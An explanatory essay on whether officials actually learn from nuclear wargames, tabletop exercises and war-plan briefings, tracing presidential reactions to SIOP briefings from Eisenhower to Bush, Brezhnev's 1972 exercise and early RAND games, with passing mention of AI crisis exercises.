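# What officials learn from wargames and tabletop exercises on nuclear and AI risk

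## What these exercises are and what would count as learning from one

Wargames, tabletop exercises and war-plan briefings present officials with a crisis that they have never faced in office, and that often nobody else has faced either. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any, and since then no leader has ordered a nuclear strike or had to respond to one. No government has had to deal with a large-scale loss of control over advanced AI. Officials in such a crisis might have minutes or days to act, and they would act on beliefs they had formed beforehand. For nuclear war, the substitutes for experience have included briefings on the American war plan and games such as Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon exercise in 1983. For AI, RAND, an American research institute, runs crisis exercises for officials.

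Scholars use games for much the same reason. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend them to political scientists for studying rare events and topics on which evidence is hard to observe. But people write a game's scenario and decide what follows from each move, whereas a historical crisis happened whether or not anyone wanted to draw a lesson from it. An official who leaves an exercise with a firm view of nuclear escalation may have found out something about escalation, or may have absorbed the scenario writer's opinion.

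### Three formats

In a war-plan briefing, leaders hear what a military plan would do, including its targets and the deaths that planners expect. They can ask questions, but nobody plays out the scenario, and no decision made in the room changes it.

For most of the Cold War, the American nuclear war plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. Before it, the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commands each drew up their own nuclear targets, which overlapped. The SIOP merged them into one plan that set out the targets, the weapons for each and the timing of the attacks. A joint staff at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command wrote the first version in 1960. Later versions added options short of an all-out attack, and the name lasted until 2003. In the wargame Proud Prophet, the American side used a modified but realistic SIOP, according to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*,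 an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants take official roles and respond to a scenario, usually within a few hours. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists purposes that include raising awareness, checking plans and "achieving changes in perceptions". In a basic tabletop, a facilitator presents an emergency and a list of problems for the group to discuss, and the scenario stays fixed. In a more advanced one, participants receive prewritten messages that change the situation during the discussion, and the facilitator uses their decisions to shape what happens next.

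A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which human players make decisions under rules, and those decisions change what happens next. Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors, quoted by Tecott (2022) in *Article Review 157*, define wargames as interactive events with "human players, immersed in scenarios, bounded by rules, and motivated by consequence-based outcomes". This definition excludes computer simulations, which have no human players, as well as brainstorming sessions, survey experiments and military exercises. It doesn't require a war, so a game about a natural disaster or a trade negotiation would qualify.

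Appleget, Kline and Wirtz (2018), in *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?*, instead use the wargame designer Peter Perla's definition, which requires players on opposing sides and excludes the use of real forces. They need this exclusion because the broadest definitions would count a field exercise with troops as a wargame.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote the academic definition with two colleagues, has since conceded that it does not fit the historical record. She directs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and said in an interview there that she noticed the problem when she began collecting old games for its archive. She and her colleagues had written a "beautiful academic definition", but the games she collected included board games, video games, exercises with a game inside them, and officials sitting around a table discussing a crisis. The Pentagon's Sigma games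 on Vietnam, which senior officials played between 1962 and 1967, came with a preface stating that they were not wargames in the usual sense. Schneider now uses the strict definition for games she designs and a loose one for games she collects.

The US government has no settled usage either. FEMA lists tabletops and games separately. The Pentagon's guidance treats a tabletop as a type of wargame, according to *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. CNA, a research organization that works for the military, proposed a large tabletop exercise to one command, and the command's analysts renamed it an "event" to avoid arguing with participants about whether it was a tabletop or a wargame, according to CNA's *Wargame for better solutions not better wargames* (2021).

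What an exercise is called matters less to what officials learn than whether their decisions change what happens next. A player who orders a limited strike sees how the people playing the other side respond, and the response may surprise even the designers. That possibility of surprise is the best reason to think a game can teach officials more than a briefing, where they learn what the planners expect.

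### The course of an exercise

Suppose a defense ministry wants to know how its senior officials would handle a nuclear explosion at sea for which no state takes responsibility. The ministry is the sponsor, which means it picks the problem and usually pays for the game. It may have its own gaming staff or turn to a contractor or research center. Some games occupy a few people for a few hours, while a Navy logistics game that GAO observed in May 2022 had over 200 participants from more than 40 organizations.

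The designers begin with a scenario, which covers the events leading up to the explosion and what each government knows when play starts. Then they assign roles. A blue team plays the ministry's own side, a red team plays the adversary, and a control team runs the scenario and stands in for the rest of the world. Some of the Pentagon's guides recommend filling the red team with intelligence analysts, who know the adversary. Some also recommend operations experts, since analysts may lack the experience to draw up a realistic plan.

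The game is played in moves. On its first move, blue might send its submarines to sea and privately tell red that it does not want a war. Control then decides whether the message arrives, how long it takes and what red can see of the submarines. Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' moves. In some games, a panel of experts does this; others use chance or a table of probabilities that the designers fixed beforehand. The next move starts from the result. Control can also introduce new problems during play by written message, simulated telephone call or video.

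Those rulings can strongly affect what officials learn. Blue's officials may conclude that a hotline can contain a crisis if control lets the message through promptly, but that signals fail if control delays it until red has already spotted the submarines. Tecott, who taught at the Naval War College, warns that adjudicators often work under time pressure, out of sight and with their own aims, and that they sometimes steer a game in the direction they want without acknowledging it.

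When play ends, the organizers hold a debrief, which American agencies call a hot wash. According to FEMA's *Hot Wash*, an experienced facilitator should keep it brief and constructive while participants discuss what worked and what needs improvement. The organizers can also hand out feedback forms at this point. They draw on the discussion and the forms to write the after-action report, which describes what happened and what they conclude from it. The report goes to the sponsor, who decides whether to use it.

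After-action reports are often the only evidence outsiders get, and they have become less informative. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that stenographers in the 1960s took down the discussion word for word, and General Curtis LeMay's frustration is still evident in the Sigma transcripts. Later reports mostly summarize, which Schneider attributes partly to the loss of stenographers and partly to embarrassment over what they had recorded. Many games now also have an outside sponsor, so report writers have that reader in mind and are likely to leave out remarks that would embarrass someone. The reports seldom show whether a player changed their mind halfway through a game.

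### Teaching the players or informing a sponsor

Educational exercises are meant to teach the players, while analytic exercises are meant to inform the sponsor, with the players serving more as a source of data. GAO makes this distinction and reviewed only analytic games.

Schneider's own research shows what an analytic game yields. One series, on cyberattacks and the systems that control nuclear weapons, ran for three years with 580 players in about 115 teams. She reports that the danger of escalation came from the misplaced confidence that cyber operations could give, and that these operations did not produce the uncertainty and fear one might expect. This finding is about how people behave, so it would hold even if none of the players changed their opinions. It is more credible because the game was run many times. Schneider says most Pentagon games take place once, or once a year, and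 one cannot tell from a single run whether a result is a general pattern or reflects the habits of the people who attended.

The purpose of an exercise also changes its design. Tecott gives the example of a designer who wants players to leave with a healthier concern that conventional fighting could turn nuclear. That designer may reasonably make escalation likely. A referee in a teaching game may likewise weight a battle toward one side to prompt a line of thought. This is sound teaching, but the game can't then serve as evidence of how likely escalation is, because the designer chose that likelihood. Conversely, a sponsor may learn a great deal from a careful research game that leaves its players' views unchanged. Many exercises for senior officials try to both teach and produce research, and an after-action report that presents "what we learned" may not make clear whether the players or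 the sponsor learned it.

### Five questions about learning

A definition of "learning" should not assume that the exercise worked. *Learning and foreign policy* (Levy, 1994), a review of how political scientists had used the idea, defines it as "a change of beliefs (or the degree of confidence in one's beliefs)", as quoted by War Room. The term also covers new beliefs, skills and procedures that a person gains by observing and interpreting experience.

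Exercises are hard to judge partly because two officials can sit through the same simulated war and interpret it differently; one may blame the plan and the other the players. Levy's definition also counts a change in confidence as learning, so someone who arrives convinced that limited nuclear war is impossible, and leaves more convinced, has learned something. Yet a rigged game would have had the same effect, and wargaming officials told GAO that designers can build a game that will probably end in a foregone conclusion. Any assessment of learning therefore has to distinguish confirmation, in which participants leave with the views they brought or the views the designers built in, from a change that the exercise justified.

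Four questions follow from Levy's definition and its application to government, and a fifth covers something that the definition leaves open:

1. What did the person believe before the exercise?
2. What did the person believe afterwards?
3. Did the exercise cause the difference?
4. Did anything change in policy?
5. Was the new belief more accurate than the old one?

Organizers rarely have good evidence of what players believed before an exercise. A feedback form completed during the debrief records what players think then and what they remember thinking before, and people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were. Establishing whether players changed their minds requires a record of their views from before the exercise.

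Even a clear change in officials' beliefs after an exercise may have another cause. Officials who attend a two-day game on AI also read the news that week and talk to colleagues at dinner. The standard way to account for this is to compare them with similar people who did not take part. Social scientists already run pairs of games that differ in one detail of the scenario to isolate that detail's effect on play, and the same logic would isolate the effect of play on belief. Without a comparison group, the next best evidence is a specific account of which moment in the exercise changed the person's mind, preferably written soon afterwards.

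Officials' beliefs can change without a change in policy, and policy can change without a change in beliefs. Levy mentions an argument by the political scientist Sarah Mendelson that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had already concluded that his country must withdraw from Afghanistan, but thought it politically infeasible. On this account, he had learned but the policy stayed the same. In the two Sigma games of 1964, the players escalated step by step against North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the control team found that this achieved little at great cost. The players included the national security adviser, the director of the CIA and members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Schneider says they went on to advocate the policies that had failed in the game, which she calls a puzzle. Their later advice alone doesn't show whether they disbelieved the result, or believed it but saw no acceptable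 alternative.

The opposite error is to credit an exercise with a policy that would have been adopted anyway. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, point out that politicians often choose a policy on other grounds and then invoke a lesson to sell it. An official can cite a wargame in the same way. A change in plans, budgets, rules or institutions counts as policy uptake only if it can be traced to the exercise. Pentagon officials told GAO that it is difficult to link any one game directly to a specific policy outcome. They added that a single game should not justify a major decision, so the absence of a clear link may partly reflect good practice.

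Levy's definition does not require the new belief to be true. Some scholars do require accuracy, but Levy wanted to explain why policies change, and he observes that incorrect learning is an important source of policy change. The omission is uncomfortable for nuclear war and advanced AI, because a vivid exercise could make an official surer of something false. A belief can also have good effects without being correct. Lebow and Zhang recall that President Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* shortly before the Cuban missile crisis. The book argued that Europe's leaders stumbled into the First World War because they did not understand its likely cost or their own military plans. Lebow and Zhang consider that history wrong, but they think the book was arguably one reason for Kennedy's caution.

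Some beliefs that officials take from an exercise are easy to check. A participant may come away with a belief about which official has the authority to shut down a data center, or how few minutes a president would have to decide on a launch. A belief about whether a limited nuclear strike would stay limited is harder to check. Players know that no city will burn, and Tecott calls it a leap to assume that they think as leaders would if millions of lives were at stake. Since there is no real outcome to check the belief against, it can only be tested indirectly, by asking whether the exercise could have come out differently and whether the participant would then have believed something else.

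## War-plan briefings and launch drills for presidents

Several American presidents ordered a different war plan after a briefing, although they could not change how the imagined war in the briefing ended. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviews the record of every president from Truman to Biden. It concludes that presidents "were horrified by plans for total nuclear war" and looked for options short of it.

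War plans rarely changed in the simple sequence these findings suggest, in which a general shows the president the numbers, the president recoils, and the military writes a less terrible plan. Much of the best-known testimony about presidents' reactions comes from memoirs, some presidents wanted changes before they heard the briefing, and the officers who kept the target list could go for years without carrying out an order.

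### Eisenhower and the first SIOP

From 1955, a small secret staff, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, worked for the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign-policy and defense advisers. Each year it imagined a nuclear war a few years ahead, estimated the losses on both sides, and briefed the president and the Council. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets government secrets declassified, published summaries of the reports from 1957 to 1963 in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014).

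| Report | Year of the imagined war | American deaths | Deaths in the Soviet bloc, including China | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1960 | 46 million with air defenses ready, 85 million otherwise | – | Devastation of both countries |
| 1958 | 1961 | 50 million | 196 million within 30 days | "Balance of strength" with the United States |
| 1959 | 1962 | 60 million within a year | 96 million in the Soviet Union | Soviet Union worse hit, war still undecided |
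| 1961 | 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month | Destruction almost too vast to assess |
| 1962 | 1965 | Millions | Millions | United States keeps its military superiority |
| 1963 | 1964–1968 | "High casualties" | "High casualties" | Very severe damage to both sides, whoever strikes first |

The briefings in 1958, 1959 and 1962 included estimates of enormous losses, along with a finding that the United States would end the exchange ahead of the Soviet Union, or at least less badly hurt. A president could leave such a briefing appalled by the deaths or reassured by the comparison.

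Eisenhower seems to have taken in both. After a briefing in 1956 he wrote in his diary of "practically total economic collapse" and of Americans "digging ourselves out of ashes, starting again", as Kos and Gibbons quote him. At the Council's meeting of 20 November 1958, the subcommittee presented a study that assumed, on his instruction, that American bombers and missiles would attack military targets and cities together, including every city in the bloc with more than 25,000 people. Moscow alone would be hit with 100 megatons, equal to 100 million tons of conventional explosive. Eisenhower thought this about right, according to the meeting notes. But he saw "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and thought it wrong to require "a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union" beyond that. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, was more troubled, and his memorandum on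 the presentation questioned the morality of so much destruction.

Eisenhower then asked which kind of retaliation would best deter the Soviet Union. The subcommittee's staff director, Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of the two. His October 1959 study favored the mix. It would cause casualties among more than 35 percent of the Soviet population and 15 percent of China's, and he expected it to leave the United States able to "prevail". Eisenhower, who had said that destruction should go no further, approved the concept on 12 February 1960, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made it the basis of the first SIOP, a plan notorious for excess.

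Much of the excess came from the required certainty of damage. Hickey wanted a 90 percent chance of the intended damage at each target, and the planners in Omaha made 90 percent or more their standard. Because a bomber might be shot down or a missile might fail, reaching that figure took several weapons per target. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, reviewed the plan in 1960 and considered this overkill. According to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007), an edition of the target staff's declassified histories, the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific agreed with him. Some worried, with reason, about fallout on friendly countries, since radiation from the strikes would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits. General Thomas Power, who ran both the Strategic Air Command and the target staff, heard the criticism and decided to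 continue under the existing guidance.

Eisenhower told an aide that what he learned about the plan frightened "the devil out of me", according to Kos and Gibbons. He still let it go ahead, and the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense approved it on 2 December 1960, seven weeks before he left office.

### Kennedy's briefings

Kennedy received his first briefing from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The imagined war began in the fall of 1963, with Soviet submarines firing missiles at American bomber bases. The officers who briefed him described deaths, fallout over 45 to 71 percent of American homes, and the collapse of the federal government and many state governments.

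This meeting may have prompted the most famous reaction to any nuclear briefing. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, wrote in a 1990 memoir that the president turned to him after such a presentation and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." Rusk was recalling a conversation from about three decades earlier, and the National Security Archive says only that the remark "may have been" made that day. Kennedy attended several other briefings on nuclear war before his death. Rusk's story is good evidence that a briefing dismayed Kennedy, but it can't show which one or what he thought beforehand.

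The surviving notes from July 1961 are sketchy. The American Prospect published them in 1994 with an article arguing that military and intelligence leaders had shown Kennedy plans for a preemptive strike on the Soviet Union in late 1963. The Archive disputes this reading. The subcommittee analyzed imaginary wars and did not write war plans, and that year's scenario began with a Soviet surprise attack. The notes record Kennedy's instruction to keep the meeting secret but leave unclear how he felt about it.

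In September 1961 Kennedy heard a briefing on the actual war plan, SIOP-62. The script, dated 13 September, survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners had cut more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which they covered with 1,060 aim points. The United States could launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons with 15 minutes' warning, or 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons with 14 hours or more to prepare.

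The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had to get ready, and hence in how many could take off. The president could choose to strike first or to retaliate, and he could spare some targets in Eastern Europe or withhold attacks on cities. The officers briefing Kennedy were responsible for the plan, and they defended it. They advised against any partial attack, which they said would carry "grave risks" because later waves of bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy the air defenses. They added that the Soviets might not notice any restraint, since so many military targets lay near cities, and that fallout would kill many millions anyway, so that "limiting attack to military targets has little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

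Eight days before the briefing, the White House memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) warned that SIOP-62 rested on two concepts that might not suit the Berlin crisis. In March, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had asked General Hickey to lay out alternative nuclear forces and objectives. The two briefings may have strengthened Kennedy's wish for more choices, but his officials were already working on them.

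SIOP-63, which took effect on 1 August 1962, offered those choices. It had five attack options, two for striking first on clear intelligence of a coming Soviet attack and three for responding once an attack was detected. Two of the five avoided cities. McNamara hoped that if the United States spared Soviet cities at first, the Soviets might spare American ones. The target staff doubted it, because nobody could know whether Moscow would reason the same way, and the communications needed to control a selective war would probably not survive the first strikes. The guidance still called for significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow, and Burr concludes that the overkill McNamara had worried about remained.

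A briefing two years later gives stronger evidence that Kennedy changed his mind. On 12 September 1963 General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, told the Council that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full exchange, even if the United States struck first. The previous year's report had found the net balance in America's favor. According to a record of the meeting made at the time, Kennedy concluded that the two powers had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that striking first no longer offered an advantage. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had already given him the main findings and some questions to ask, so Kennedy may have reached his conclusion before Johnson spoke. Either way, the new analysis is a plausible cause of the change.

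Others at the same meeting drew different lessons. Johnson thought nuclear war had become impossible as long as rational men governed. Rusk replied that if each side believed the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them might be tempted to push too far. The SIOP, the U.S. plan for nuclear war, kept its option for a first strike.

The subcommittee did not last much longer. James Goodby, who had served on its staff, recalled in 2014 that a briefing on a military crisis in Europe had made McNamara "visibly angry", apparently because it gave the military an independent channel to the White House. The next day, McNamara proposed abolishing the subcommittee. In his memorandum to President Johnson, he cited only duplication with other offices. The annual briefings had ended by early 1965.

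### Nixon, Kissinger and smaller attacks

Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, went to the Pentagon for their first SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after the inauguration. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr 2005) collects the documents on what followed. The smallest attack option used 1,750 weapons, according to Kos and Gibbons, who describe Nixon as "visibly horrified". His chief of staff reported that the president "obviously worries about the lightly tossed about millions of deaths", as quoted by the History News Network.

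According to the National Security Archive, Nixon and Kissinger were surprised partly because they also found the attack options unbelievable and unusable in a crisis. If the Soviets moved against an ally and an American president threatened an attack that would lead to his own country's destruction, Moscow might not believe him. Kissinger wanted plans for smaller strikes so that the government would not be "paralyzed in a crisis".

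Someone who mainly objects to the deaths would want fewer weapons, or at least smaller strikes once a war had begun, while an official worried about credibility wants strikes that a president might really order. Kissinger had both concerns. He asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people, but when he saw some of the limited options in 1974, he thought many of them "too timid". "Too mild a nuclear option is likely to convince the enemy to persevere," he said, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*.

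Nixon ordered new plans on 17 January 1974, almost exactly five years after the briefing. His directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 242, called for "limited employment options". In April, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger turned it into instructions for the military. Some officials doubted that anyone could use a few nuclear weapons without starting a general war, while others worried about allies or that limited options would make nuclear use more likely.

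Accounts differ on how much the directive achieved. A Carter administration review in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy* called it "a major step", partly because it gave civilian leaders a greater role in nuclear planning. Kos and Gibbons found that the revised SIOP of 1976 still contained no limited options. Burr dates usable limited options to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Frank Miller, the Pentagon official who later reviewed the plans, dates them to the late 1980s because he thought the earlier "limited" strikes were so large that Soviet leaders could not have told them from a major attack. The Joint Chiefs had warned Kennedy of much the same problem in 1961.

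### Carter takes part in a drill

Jimmy Carter had studied reactor technology and nuclear physics as a naval officer and probably needed less instruction about what nuclear weapons do than any other president. On 6 October 1977 he went further than his predecessors by taking part in a drill, Ivory Item, which simulated Soviet missiles heading for the United States. It tested the emergency telephone conference in which a president would hear the warning and choose a response.

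After taking part in a launch drill, Carter asked for fewer people on the call and for the attack options on a single sheet of paper, since he would have no time to read a handbook. The National Security Archive, drawing on declassified documents and a former official's recollections, reports that his comments led to changes in the SIOP handbook and strict limits on who could join the call. Officials were told to destroy any records of his part in the drill. Whether he ordered retaliation during the drill is still classified.

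Kos and Gibbons call this the first nuclear war game with a president in it, but the lesson Carter demonstrably took from it was closer to that of a fire drill. He learned that a procedure was too slow and asked for a faster one. He could check this on the spot, and the changes followed directly from what he had tried to do.

Carter asked for much the same as Nixon on the larger plan. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he was dissatisfied with how the military had carried out the 1974 directive. An October 1978 exercise called Nifty Nugget added to his advisers' worries about command and communications, which informed the studies behind his nuclear strategy. On 25 July 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which ordered a SIOP with "flexible sub-options". The exercise was one of several causes of this policy, and it contributed through staff work. Carter had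 six months left in office, and his successor would decide on the plans themselves.

### Reagan in 1982 and 1983

In October 1981, Ronald Reagan approved new guidance for the SIOP, the U.S. nuclear war plan, that called for limited options and the ability to fight a long nuclear war. He had discussed the plan with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before his inauguration, but he did not receive a full briefing until 26 February 1982. The outline and related papers, in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, show that the briefers planned to say that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defense, and that the shelters and command posts meant for the president would probably be targets too.

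The briefers also planned to tell Reagan that he could order a major attack, launch missiles while Soviet ones were still in flight, or spare particular cities. But according to Miller, the target staff had defined "city" so that an order to spare cities would still have left them all in ruins. The staff also treated launching under attack as a matter for military judgment. If the briefers followed the outline, Reagan left the room with a false belief about his powers. He couldn't have corrected it by asking better questions, because even the civilians who worked for him at the Pentagon had no access to the details.

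The briefing prepared Reagan for Ivy League 82, an exercise that ran from 1 to 5 March alongside two others on continuity of government. Reagan watched while William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president and Richard Helms, a former CIA director, played the vice president. In the scenario, which the Wall Street Journal reported a few weeks later, fighting spread across several regions and both sides used single or small nuclear weapons. On the fourth day, the Soviet Union struck with 5,000 megatons and killed the president, and Helms ordered a nuclear attack under the SIOP. According to a later, unsourced account, the players applauded.

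Records from the time do not show what Reagan thought of this. He visited the Situation Room on the first day, but his diary mentions only work on speeches. At the end he telephoned the players to say that "the nation is better off for what has been done", a conventional courtesy. Thomas Reed, the aide who organized the briefings, wrote in a 2004 memoir that Reagan watched the map turn into "a sea of red", and that his questions showed him "working to understand the incredible consequences of a nuclear exchange". Reed was present, but he was also describing the success of his own project.

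Officials reported specific problems after the exercises. The Pentagon's policy chief, Fred Iklé, thought the hotline to Moscow needed better preparation. The CIA found that unfiltered intelligence reports had swamped the exercise president. Richard Schweiker, the secretary of health and one of the designated successors, had trouble following the SIOP briefing even though he had served on the armed services committees of both houses of Congress. A CIA official wrote that the command post became absorbed in how to reconstitute Congress while bombers were still three hours from their targets. In September 1982 Reagan approved a directive on preserving the government in wartime, which included a scheme for hiding potential presidents. The exercises had tested this scheme, but work on it had begun under Carter.

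In the fall of 1983 Reagan received another SIOP briefing, which has become part of the story of his turn toward arms control. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* reports an estimate of at least 60 million deaths even in a "winnable" war. Kos and Gibbons quote Reagan as writing that the briefing described a chain of events that "could lead to the end of civilization". They attribute the line to his diary, but it appears in his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, so it is safer to treat it as recollection.

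Even if Reagan said it the same evening, it would be hard to credit the briefing with changing his mind. He had proposed a missile shield in March 1983. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and his diary for that month does record a reaction, that "we have to do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, a nuclear command exercise that alarmed some in Moscow, though the White House took the alarm seriously only later. The National Security Archive says that Reagan had feared nuclear weapons for years, and that before he took office his advisers wondered whether he would retaliate at all on warning of an attack. A reviewer for War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, was once skeptical that Reagan truly wanted to abolish the weapons, but came to accept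 it after two decades with the records. The 1983 briefing probably gave Reagan vivid new support for a view he already held.

### Civilians reach the target list

Miller took charge of strategic forces policy at the Pentagon in October 1981 and noticed that the plans did not match what presidents had asked for, but his office could not find out why. Civilians had to send questions about the SIOP through an assistant secretary to the Joint Staff, which passed them to the target staff in Nebraska. Months later the answer came back that the civilians had "no need to know". Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, likewise explains that the orders of Carter and Reagan had so little effect because the target staff worked in isolation and nobody from outside checked its plans against the president's instructions.

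This changed in 1985, when responsibility for nuclear targeting moved to Miller's office. With the support of Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, his team added limited options to the plan before Reagan left office. After George H. W. Bush became president in 1989, Miller turned to the number of targets. The new secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, approved a "zero based" review, which required a new justification for every target. The review concluded that the United States needed 3,500 strategic weapons, far below the limits of the START I treaty.

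Bush's response to his own briefing would fit this result. He said, "I had no idea we had so many weapons," and asked what they were for. Kos and Gibbons do not claim, however, that his surprise led to the review. The review continued work that Miller had begun under Reagan, and the Soviet Union was losing its hold on Eastern Europe in the same years. Presidents had been asking for a different plan since 1961, but they had lacked a group of civilians with access to the target list, the authority to question it and the patience to go through it.

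### Were presidents horrified?

Kos and Gibbons are more careful in the body of their study than in the heading, writing that "many presidents were chastened or even horrified". The evidence supports this milder claim well. A diary and a set of minutes document Eisenhower's reaction, but the evidence for other presidents is thinner than the number of quotations suggests. Bill Clinton's chief of staff inferred Clinton's reaction partly from his body language. Barack Obama told an adviser that his 2008 briefing had been among the most sobering experiences of his life, but he did not say it horrified him. Such anecdotes are also biased toward the claim, because an aide is more likely to remember a president who looked shaken than one who stayed calm.

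A president's horror at a briefing is also weak evidence that he learned something. No president needed a briefing to know that nuclear war would be terrible, and Carter and Reagan had thought about it for years. Surprise at a particular fact is better evidence, because it shows what the president did not know beforehand and what the briefing told him. Bush had been vice president for eight years, with access to nuclear briefings, and still did not know how many weapons there were. Nixon apparently did not expect that the smallest attack would use 1,750 weapons.

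Leaders can be horrified by nuclear war and still disagree about what to do next. Kennedy, Nixon, Carter and Reagan all sought more options, which might save millions of lives in a war but might also make a president readier to start using nuclear weapons. Reagan also wanted a missile shield. Obama asked how many weapons the country needed, and the Pentagon answered that 1,000 deployed warheads would be enough, compared with the 1,550 allowed by the treaty then in force. He left the arsenal as it was when Russia did not take up his offer to negotiate.

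In November 1963, Air Force Colonel William Smith, an aide to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw a related danger in the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's draft study of how to control and end a nuclear war. He commented that some readers might object that it "makes the unreal seem possible". The same objection applies to any list of limited strikes shown to a president, because planners who describe a controlled nuclear war in detail may persuade him that he could control one.

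### Brezhnev's exercise of 1972

General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the Soviet General Staff, told an American interviewer in September 1992 about an exercise that frightened Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader. The National Security Archive later published the interview. The General Staff held the exercise in 1972, the last of three on the consequences of a nuclear war that began with an American first strike. Brezhnev attended with the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. Officers presented computer model results in which 80 million Soviet citizens died, 85 percent of industry was lost, the armed forces fell to a thousandth of their strength, and lethal radiation covered the European part of the country.

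Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three real missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich was standing two places away, next to the defense minister, Andrei Grechko. He remembered that Brezhnev was pale, that his hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times whether this was really just an exercise.

This account rests on one officer's memory of events twenty years earlier, recorded just after his country had dissolved. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the American contractors who ran the interviews acknowledged that time distorts such testimony. But Danilevich was an eyewitness, and other interviewees in the collection also said that Soviet leaders of the period dreaded nuclear war. They may have dreaded it well before 1972, since a 1968 Defense Ministry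 study had found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

The interviews conflict on how the dread affected planning. Danilevich said that after 1972 the General Staff planned to strike first because it expected whichever side struck first to win. Burr and Savranskaya conclude from the wider evidence that Soviet doctrine never included an unprovoked first strike, although for years the military kept an option to preempt an American attack if it saw one coming. The two accounts may partly describe the same plans in different words.

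Danilevich also described a briefing that seems to have worked. In the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. Soviet officers explained what the fallout from such strikes would do to Cuba, and Castro changed his position considerably.

The General Staff never published Danilevich's summary of the 1972 study because it judged the contents too damaging to morale and resolve. In later studies, analysts adjusted the models to assume that more warheads would fail or miss and that fewer would explode at ground level, where they produce the most fallout. These changes lowered the predicted destruction, which according to Danilevich made nuclear war look more acceptable to decision-makers until the early to mid-1980s.

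## Nuclear crisis games and Proud Prophet

The best-known surprise in a crisis game came in 1983, when Proud Prophet ended in a general nuclear war that neither side had wanted. Many writers say it destroyed officials' belief in limited nuclear war, in which both sides use some nuclear weapons and then stop. The game's designers drew on three decades of experiments, most of which had not ended in general nuclear war.

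### RAND's rival games, and Berlin in 1961

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND built competing games about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reconstructs both games from RAND's archives.

In the mathematicians' game, the players ran 19 countries among them, each with an economy of five commodities, and a preset table determined the damage from a hydrogen bomb. A country that had not been attacked the year before lost half its capital and 30 percent of its population in a first strike. In one round, the American and Soviet players began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running the Middle East then occupied both countries.

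RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and wrote their own game. They ran it four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in any round. Regional specialists played the governments, and three American diplomats joined them for the last round. Players submitted their moves secretly to referees, who could leak them to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader.

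W. P. Davison, one of the social scientists, wrote that people who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print became as cautious in the game as the leaders they had criticized, and that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. When he ran a version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a student who was a staunch Democrat said at the debrief that they felt some sympathy for John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, for the first time.

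Davison's examples are specific, but he was promoting the format, and the only record of the players' earlier views is what they happened to write or say in class. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that the realism of the social scientists' game led to restraint by making players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but the two games also differed in who played, what players could see and how long they had to think. The social scientists' Soviet team also chose a "peaceful" foreign policy, so the American team spent much of its time arguing with the French and never had to decide what to do while losing a war.

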